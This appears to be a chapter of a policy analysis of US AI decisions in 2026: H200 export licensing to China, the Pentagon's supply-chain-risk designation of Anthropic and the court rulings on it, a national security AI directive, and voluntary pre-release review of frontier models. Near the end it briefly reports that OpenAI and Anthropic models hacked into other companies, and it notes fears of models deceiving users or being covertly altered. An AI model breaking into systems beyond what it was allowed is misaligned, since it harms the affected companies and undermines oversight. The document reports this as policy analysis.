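The Commerce Department wrote the terms into a regulation on January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously started from a presumption that they would deny a license. They would now judge each application on its merits if the chip fell below two limits. Its total processing performance, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, had to be under 21,000. Its memory bandwidth had to be under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter also had to certify that:

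- American customers would not have to wait longer for their chips, and production for China would not use up factory capacity they needed;
- total shipments of the product to China would be no more than half of those to customers in the United States;
- the Chinese buyer would screen its own customers and block unauthorized remote users;
- an independent American laboratory would test samples before export.

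The bureau said the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The conditions could meet that standard even if the United States lost most of its lead.

### What a sale changes

Reuters cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, and that Blackwell is about 1.5 times as fast as the H200 at training. If raw performance were all that mattered, a training run that would take a Chinese company six months on 10,000 H20s would take a little over one month on 10,000 H200s and about three weeks on 10,000 Blackwells. Real runs also depend on memory and the connections between chips, so these times are rough.

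By this measure, Blackwell's advantage over the best chip China could legally buy fell from about ninefold to 1.5-fold. American companies would still have far more chips, but the sale removed most of their lead in chip quality for training.

Selling H200s to China gives up less of the American lead in running models. The institute estimates that Blackwell runs models about five times as fast as the H200, so a Chinese company with 10,000 H200s could run about a fifth as many copies of a given model as an American company with 10,000 Blackwells. That gap would matter a great deal if the copies were doing AI research.

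### Does selling keep China dependent?

Administration officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling Blackwells and selling nothing, a person familiar with their thinking told Reuters. They believed that selling nothing would help Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, which uses the money to develop its next chip and can later sell that chip around the world. Engineers who use Nvidia chips write their code for Nvidia's software, and switching means rewriting and retesting much of that code. As long as Chinese companies keep buying Nvidia chips, Washington can threaten to cut them off.

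Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for years that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a milder form of the idea is also official policy. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) declared a commitment to the "global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes.

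Critics in both parties thought the sales gave up America's main advantage. Several Democratic senators called the H200 decision a "colossal economic and national security failure" that would help China build deadlier weapons and carry out more effective cyberattacks. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, predicted that China would copy Nvidia's technology, mass-produce it and try to drive the company out of business.

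If Moolenaar is right, selling chips to China doesn't create lasting dependence, because China will use American chips only while it develops its own. Threatening to cut off supply also gives Washington limited leverage, because a cutoff stops only future deliveries. H200s already installed in data centers would keep working for years.

The administration's best reply is that a ban makes China develop its own chips faster. Whether this is right depends on how soon Huawei could make good chips in large numbers. It also depends on whether Chinese leaders would let their companies become dependent on American chips, which became clear within months.

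### Beijing turns the chips away

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had vocally supported looser chip controls, according to Platformer. By January 13, 2026, he was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing American strategy, according to a headline in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the export bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But Beijing restricted imports to protect demand for Chinese chips. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company was allowed up to 100,000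 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

By November, several large Chinese internet companies each had about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The institute estimates that the chips in Hong Kong could match 400,000 Blackwells for training models but only 120,000 for running them.

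On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter ending October 25. If the 25% tax applied to the full price, the government made about $600 million, roughly the revenue it collects every hour. The money alone can't explain why Trump accepted the risk. Good relations with Xi and the wishes of an important American company are more plausible reasons.

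Beijing's refusal undermines the administration's argument, because China can't become dependent on chips that stay in a Hong Kong warehouse. It also means the sales have so far done less damage than the critics feared. Neither the administration nor its critics can claim much credit for this, because China made the decision.

### Washington tightens again

In mid-November 2026 the administration moved to close a loophole that lets Chinese companies rent time over the internet on Nvidia Blackwell chips they can't buy, in countries such as Malaysia. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell-generation chips, possibly in data centers abroad. If so, China was not as far behind in hardware as the limits on sales suggested.

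The new rule requires overseas data centers that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their users. It also adds license requirements for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia at least $44 billion in data center revenue the next year, which made it a much costlier signal than a speech about dominance.

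Officials disagreed about how strict to be. The Commerce Department's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that same week, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they left the chip dispute unresolved.

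Congress moved closer to restricting chip sales in 2026. The year before, Nvidia had lobbied, with White House support, to remove a chip measure from the annual defense bill. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Republican senator Jim Banks got his act into the Senate's version of the next bill in July 2026. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a slate of chip restrictions for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

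*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include in a package. Banks's bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Another would require the Commerce Department to ensure that exported chips are tracked, and the third would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines. Congress had not passed the package by December 4. If it does, a president will have to get the law changed before offering Xi Blackwell chips in a trade deal.

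### Market share or AGI first?

"Dominance" can mean that most of the world runs on American technology, or that the United States reaches AGI first. A government that cared only about reaching AGI first would not sell a rival the chips it needs to catch up, especially for only an hour's revenue. Trump was willing to give up some of the lead for other things, which is good evidence that he was not pursuing AGI above all else. But he did hold back the Blackwells, so he still cared about the lead.

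If dominance means reaching AGI first, a slowdown in AI development threatens the whole policy. If it means market share, officials can tolerate a short delay to new models, but they would find it harder to accept a cap on computing power, because the cap would also cut Nvidia's sales.

However, Trump's advisers may have approved the sales because they thought AGI was far away. Sacks had called it overhyped four months before the H200 decision. If so, they would have thought they were giving up little by helping China toward it. The decision therefore shows what the administration would trade when it felt safe, and is weaker evidence of what it would do when frightened. Fear could lead officials to tighten chip controls and speed up AI development at home, without slowing any American company. Platformer predicted in May 2026 that those who wanted faster AI would lose influence, leading to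 a push for tighter controls. That push came, but the suspected smuggling contributed to it at least as much as worry about AI itself.

### A smaller lead and a slowdown

Chip sales also affect how long the United States could pause alone without losing its lead. CAISI's 2026 estimates of that lead ranged from about four to eight months, depending on the model and skill. If China kept going at the same pace, a three-month American pause would cut an eight-month lead to five months and a four-month lead to one. Vance's worry that China would not stop becomes more serious as the lead shrinks, so selling chips makes a unilateral slowdown harder to accept.

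Chip sales that narrow the American lead might make a joint slowdown easier to agree on. Chinese leaders have little reason to sign an agreement that freezes their country far behind, and American leaders have less reason to refuse one when they can't count on staying ahead. Chip tracking of the kind now before Congress could help verify such an agreement, although it would have to cover chips in American data centers as well. Washington could also offer chips in return for Chinese cooperation on safety, but Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it would value the offer less than American officials once assumed.

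## Military AI and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On January 9, 2026, six days before the Commerce Department published its rule on H200 sales, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI much faster. Less than two months later, he banned one of the leading American models from military work because its developer, Anthropic, would not let the Pentagon use it for everything the law allows. The dispute tested how much useful AI Trump's officials would give up to keep control of how the military uses it, while the chip decisions were a test of how much of the American lead Trump would trade away.

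### The January 2026 strategy memorandum

Hegseth's six-page memorandum is titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), using the administration's name for the Defense Department. It was one of three memorandums the department issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth began by quoting Trump's January 2025 order on AI dominance, then told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

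He started seven projects to set the pace. One develops AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.) Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A third, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million soldiers and civilians access to leading commercial models. Hegseth set these deadlines, among others:

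| Deadline | Order |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Each service, combatant command and defense agency picks at least three more AI projects to speed up |
| 60 days | Each part of the department submits a plan for hiring AI specialists |
| 90 days | The Chief Digital and AI Office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
| Six months | The first users demonstrate the seven projects |
| 180 days (July 8) | Contracts for AI services include standard "any lawful use" language |
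| Continuing | The newest models reach the military within 30 days of public release |

Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that met monthly and could waive any requirement not written into a statute. His list of possible "blockers" included "test and evaluation and certification".

He wrote under the heading "Speed Wins" that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He then told the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how quickly the seven projects put AI into use.

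Hegseth did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for getting a model to do what its developers and users intend. Managers use it for getting offices to agree on a plan, and he may have meant that, since the surrounding sentences are about how fast the department works. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* interprets the phrase in the technical sense. It also reports that a later Navy strategy, which would put AI agents on warships, repeats the trade-off.

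If Hegseth meant the technical sense, this is probably the plainest statement by any senior official that speed matters more than the danger of misaligned AI. But he was writing about how soon soldiers should get models that companies had already released. A badly aligned military tool can kill people, but the department can usually withdraw it afterward. It might not be able to withdraw AI that improves itself, so an official could accept the first risk and refuse the second.

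### The ultimatum

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By summer 2025, the company had a Top Secret facility clearance and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see or technically block what the military asked Claude to do.

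In the fall of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address"; if he was right, a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

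Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

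Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and similar users would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies started removing Claude within days.

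Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning one of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the designation does in law

The legal effect is much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. He first cited Section 3252, a law Congress wrote in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military systems through global supply chains. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, meaning a computer system used for things like intelligence, commanding forces or operating weapons. The secretary can exclude a risky supplier from contracts for those systems, but he must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure will do, and notify Congress.

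Section 3252 gives him no power over other agencies, and it doesn't let him order military contractors to stop unrelated business with a supplier. The Justice Department conceded much of this in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, government lawyers said contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. A contractor could even use Claude, under a general license, to write software for a Pentagon national security system, but it couldn't hire Anthropic as a subcontractor on the project.

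Hegseth made a separate designation under Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, describes this law as rarely used. In its brief to the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the two designations rest on different legal authority. It challenged them in different courts, filing both cases on March 9. By then the Pentagon's chief information officer had given the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems.

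### Two courts, two answers

Lin temporarily blocked Trump's instruction and the Section 3252 designation on March 26, and ruled against the government on most claims on August 27. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and given it no chance to respond beforehand, and that the designation did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

The department's justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim because Anthropic can't access a model once the military has installed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The government still distrusted the company, largely because of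 its public statements. Lin noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit gave Hegseth much more latitude on the Section 4713 designation, refusing on April 8 to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

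On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This worry is more plausible than Michael's, because a company that can't alter an installed model could still train the next one to refuse certain tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

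Judges Katsas and Neomi Rao also said at that hearing that Claude was unpredictable and a black box. Less than two months before the designation, Hegseth had told the department to accept imperfect alignment, though he may not have meant the word as researchers do. His lawyers were now defending a ban partly by arguing that nobody can be sure what a model will do. Accidents and deliberate sabotage are different risks, so the two positions don't strictly conflict, but the department worried far more about an opaque model when it distrusted the company that made it.

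The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar it from defense work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's dealings with other agencies and contractors' unrelated business with the company. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

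Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to their limits. A commander in combat can't wait for that call, and voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president. These are good reasons for the military to buy from another supplier, but they don't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude.

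### The June 2026 national security directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. It replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which Trump had left in force for 16 months. He told agencies to speed up their use of AI for intelligence and war fighting and to give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". He also told them to buy from several suppliers so that no single company became indispensable. Eight AI companies had already agreed in May to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

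Trump also wanted to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies, though agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that most observers saw this rule as a response to the legal fight. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that discovered a model it had delivered was deceiving users could warn the Pentagon, but officials would decide whether to switch the model off.

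The directive prohibits national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This does not answer Amodei's objection, which was about surveillance that lawmakers had failed to anticipate. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the directive's assurances about civil liberties as "lip service".

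Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The existing version dates from 2023, according to FOX 29's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trump wanted the new version to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, but he did not say when a person must approve a strike. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that the update could radically change how the United States fights with AI. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous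 Warfare Command*).

In January, Hegseth had listed testing among the possible blockers, but Trump's June directive requires "rigorous" testing and requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the directive and Trump's order on frontier models three days earlier as a turn toward caution.

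Klare is right about the change in tone, but commanders who want to use AI everywhere also want it to obey orders, so these requirements fit a policy of speed as well as one of caution. The directive doesn't cover AI that accelerates AI research. By replacing Biden's memorandum, it formally ended his request for tests in that area, though the deadline for them had passed more than a year earlier. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may cover the subject.

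### What the ban cost, and who paid

The Pentagon gave up a model that Hegseth had praised, which makes the ban a stronger signal than any speech about dominance. But the government lost less than it first appeared to. Lin's March order let other agencies resume using Claude after a month, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. In April, officials were also discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and according to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. Anthropic had more to lose, since it estimated that the full set of restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

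Hegseth accepted this downside for the sake of control. He wanted the military to use Claude for more purposes, and neither he nor Trump asked Anthropic to build weaker models or build them more slowly. The ban restricted one company for being too cautious and did not slow frontier research, so it is weak evidence about whether the administration would slow that research after a warning.

The dispute is better evidence about how officials treat AI companies. Vance had presented the administration as an opponent of heavy-handed government, but Hegseth was ready to compel a company to supply its product, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help with the phase-out. Officials this willing to use power over a developer could also use it to stop dangerous work if they believed the danger was real.

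They might not believe the news, however, if it came from Anthropic. Amodei had given the government a modest warning that his own product was not safe enough for certain jobs, and the government punished the company after he said so publicly. Thirty-eight people from major AI companies told Lin's court that the punishment would discourage debate among those who best understand AI's potential for "catastrophic misuse". Anthropic still published its warning about recursive self-improvement in June. By then, Hegseth had publicly accused the company of using its ethical concerns to "seize veto power" over the military, so officials who agreed with him already had a reason to distrust the warning.

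## Pre-release review of frontier models, April to June 2026

On April 7, 2026, while still fighting the supply chain designation in court, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that surpassed human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a month the White House was considering government review of frontier models before their release. Anthropic was warning about hacking, not self-accelerating AI. But this was the first time a particular model had frightened the Trump administration, so what officials did next was the best evidence so far of how they respond to danger.

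### Why officials believed Anthropic

Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to about 50 companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's count, the model had found thousands of flaws. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model.

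Officials had some reason to be skeptical, since Trump had vowed in February to stop doing business with Anthropic and some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy. But others could check the claim. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and found it a "step up" from earlier ones, and the National Security Agency (NSA) used it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

Even David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, was persuaded. In *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, Boak and O'Brien (2026) quote him as saying that one always has to ask whether Anthropic's alarms are "part of their Chicken Little routine", but that this one was "more on the real side". He reasoned that as models get better at writing code, they also get better at finding bugs, and then at combining several bugs into an attack.

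A warning of self-accelerating AI would be harder to confirm than a claim that a model can find software flaws. A government tester can watch the model find a flaw and check whether it lets an attacker in. A claim that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research depends partly on a guess about how fast the work would have gone without AI.

### From the April meeting to a draft order

White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Bessent met with Dario Amodei on April 17. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Arab News' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together*. When reporters asked Trump about it that day, he said, "I have no idea," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). His staff were evidently working on the problem before he took much interest in it.

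By the end of the month the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to expand access to 120 companies, partly on security grounds. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that officials also worried Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both those companies and the government, and that Anthropic replied, "Compute is not a constraint". Officials wanted both to keep a dangerous tool from spreading and to make sure the government got enough of it.

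*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) called this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but officials examined its expansion to new users less closely. The White House's opposition did not last long, since Anthropic announced on June 2 that it had added another 150 organizations.

On May 4 the New York Times reported that Trump might sign an order creating a working group of technology executives and officials to design oversight of new models. One option was a formal government review, possibly similar to Britain's. Officials had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them. CAISI announced its new testing agreements on May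 5.

Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further and suggested that the administration would license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Wiles rebuked him on social media, saying that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

Agencies also fought over who would run the reviews. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead, but the intelligence agencies wanted the job too. The intelligence agencies had a reasonable case, since CAISI's experts don't necessarily have the classified information or advanced hacking skills needed to judge such a model. Bessent had led much of the response to Mythos, and the draft order gave his Treasury Department a central role in finding and fixing software flaws. One industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had in this (*Anti-"doomer" feedback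 derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

Some of Trump's supporters wanted much more than the draft offered. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed an open letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, 79% of Republican voters favored government safety tests before release, and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. An advocacy group's poll may overstate support, but these majorities are large.

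### The canceled signing of May 21

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the following afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington.

Sacks did the most to stop the order. According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last minute calls*, Michael Kratsios, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House staff secretary Will Scharf had briefed him on the draft, and he had signaled that he could accept it. But late on Wednesday he began to raise objections, and on Thursday morning he phoned Trump without telling the officials who had worked on the order.

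Sacks argued that a voluntary review would become licensing in practice, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. He said companies would then release models more slowly, and China could take the lead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. They and Sacks had found allies on the National Economic Council's staff and in Vance's office, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. Musk denied killing the order, The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reported.

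Anthropic and OpenAI supported the draft. Vance's theory, that leading companies ask for rules in order to burden smaller ones, doesn't explain this split very well. A review limited to the most capable models would have delayed the leading companies first, yet they supported it. Zuckerberg and Musk, who opposed it, also ran large companies. Musk's company had agreed two weeks earlier to let CAISI test its models before release, so he had no objection to testing itself.

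Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said the United States was leading China and everybody else, and he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

This episode is some of the best evidence from the period for taking the dominance posture at face value. The draft was voluntary and gave officials no power to stop a release, but an appeal to the race with China was enough to defeat it in a morning. Sacks had accepted in April that the danger was real, but this did not change his conclusion because his objections were about licensing and China. Better evidence of danger would not have answered either objection.

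In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be. They acknowledged that it had drawbacks. A company that joined would release its model later than one that didn't, and CAISI might not have enough staff, since companies had recently released six models in three months. Officials who helped choose which outsiders got early access could also favor their friends. But canceling the order still left the government involved in AI, with officials making demands through back channels, as they had over Mythos, which Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called "opaque and essentially lawless".

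### The order of June 2

The cancellation left Trump's senior staff split into three camps, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). Executives at several of the largest AI companies then told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models would only become more powerful. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that officials worked on the text over the weekend and that Wiles, Bessent and Sacks attended a meeting about it on Monday, June 1. Trump signed the order the next day without a ceremony.

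The signed text is nearly identical to the leaked draft, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The main change is that the government gets up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) credits Sacks with shortening the period and keeping the review voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

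Sacks publicly praised the order because it "expressly forbids" a licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The draft he had helped stop contained an identical clause, so the order's wording did nothing new to address his fear of licensing. But the shorter window was a real concession. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong post, points out that 90 days is longer than a product cycle, so a company could have had its next model ready before the government finished with the last one.

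Most of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is about defending computer systems. Trump gave agencies 30 days to make protecting their own networks a priority. He told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs, and he wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get better security tools. The review of frontier models takes up one section, and it is meant to work like this:

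1. A company asks whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the term. The NSA's director decides, using a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold that agencies share with developers only as they see fit.
2. If the model counts, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
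3. The company and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
4. The company releases the model more widely when it chooses. The order gives nobody the power to stop it.

News reports generally said the 30 days came before public release. In the text, they come before release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer.

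Companies that don't take part face no penalty. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warned that these companies might find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that officials could "weaponize" the NSA director's discretion against a company they were in a dispute with, such as Anthropic. Anthropic welcomed the order.

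The clause on licensing is weaker than Sacks suggested. It says that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license or permit, so officials can still use their powers under other laws. Trump also gave up little by including it because, as Just Security argues, he could not lawfully have created a general licensing system without a statute.

### The unpublished framework

Trump gave his officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents. Trump's order makes the cyber tests classified, but not the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

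The next day, officials went through the framework with those three companies, as well as Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller firms. The attendee list is the closest thing to a public list of participants, though attending a briefing doesn't commit a company to submitting its models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that other developers might not join because they knew too little about the framework.

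Most of what is known about the text comes from people at those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the models must stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so no single agency is in charge.

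Open-weight models are exempt, though officials told companies they were considering including them (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). The review doesn't reach Chinese developers either. A source told Axios that the review relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

The White House kept the framework private at a time when OpenAI had confirmed that its models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July, and Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents of its own. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had praised parts of the 2025 action plan, objected that this was "not a handshake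 deal with tech companies" (Fortune, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about it.

### A reversal, or a gesture?

Platformer described the change of mind as genuine and as a return to a Biden-era idea. In June, Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need to redo something it had hastily dismantled.

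Officials had started to take the danger of hacking seriously, but their policy changed less than their tone. The July 2025 action plan had already called for voluntary national security tests of frontier models, and CAISI was running them. Trump's order requires nothing and covers only hacking, whereas Biden's 2023 order imposed a reporting requirement and covered several kinds of danger. Trump's order is closer to the voluntary testing commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023, a comparison Levi and colleagues make.

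In June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent the letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The text of the order fits the view that it was an empty gesture, and Frazier and Rozenshtein had said of the draft that voluntary measures were the most this administration would do on AI policy. Their judgment was reasonable on May 26, but the letter showed that it was wrong.

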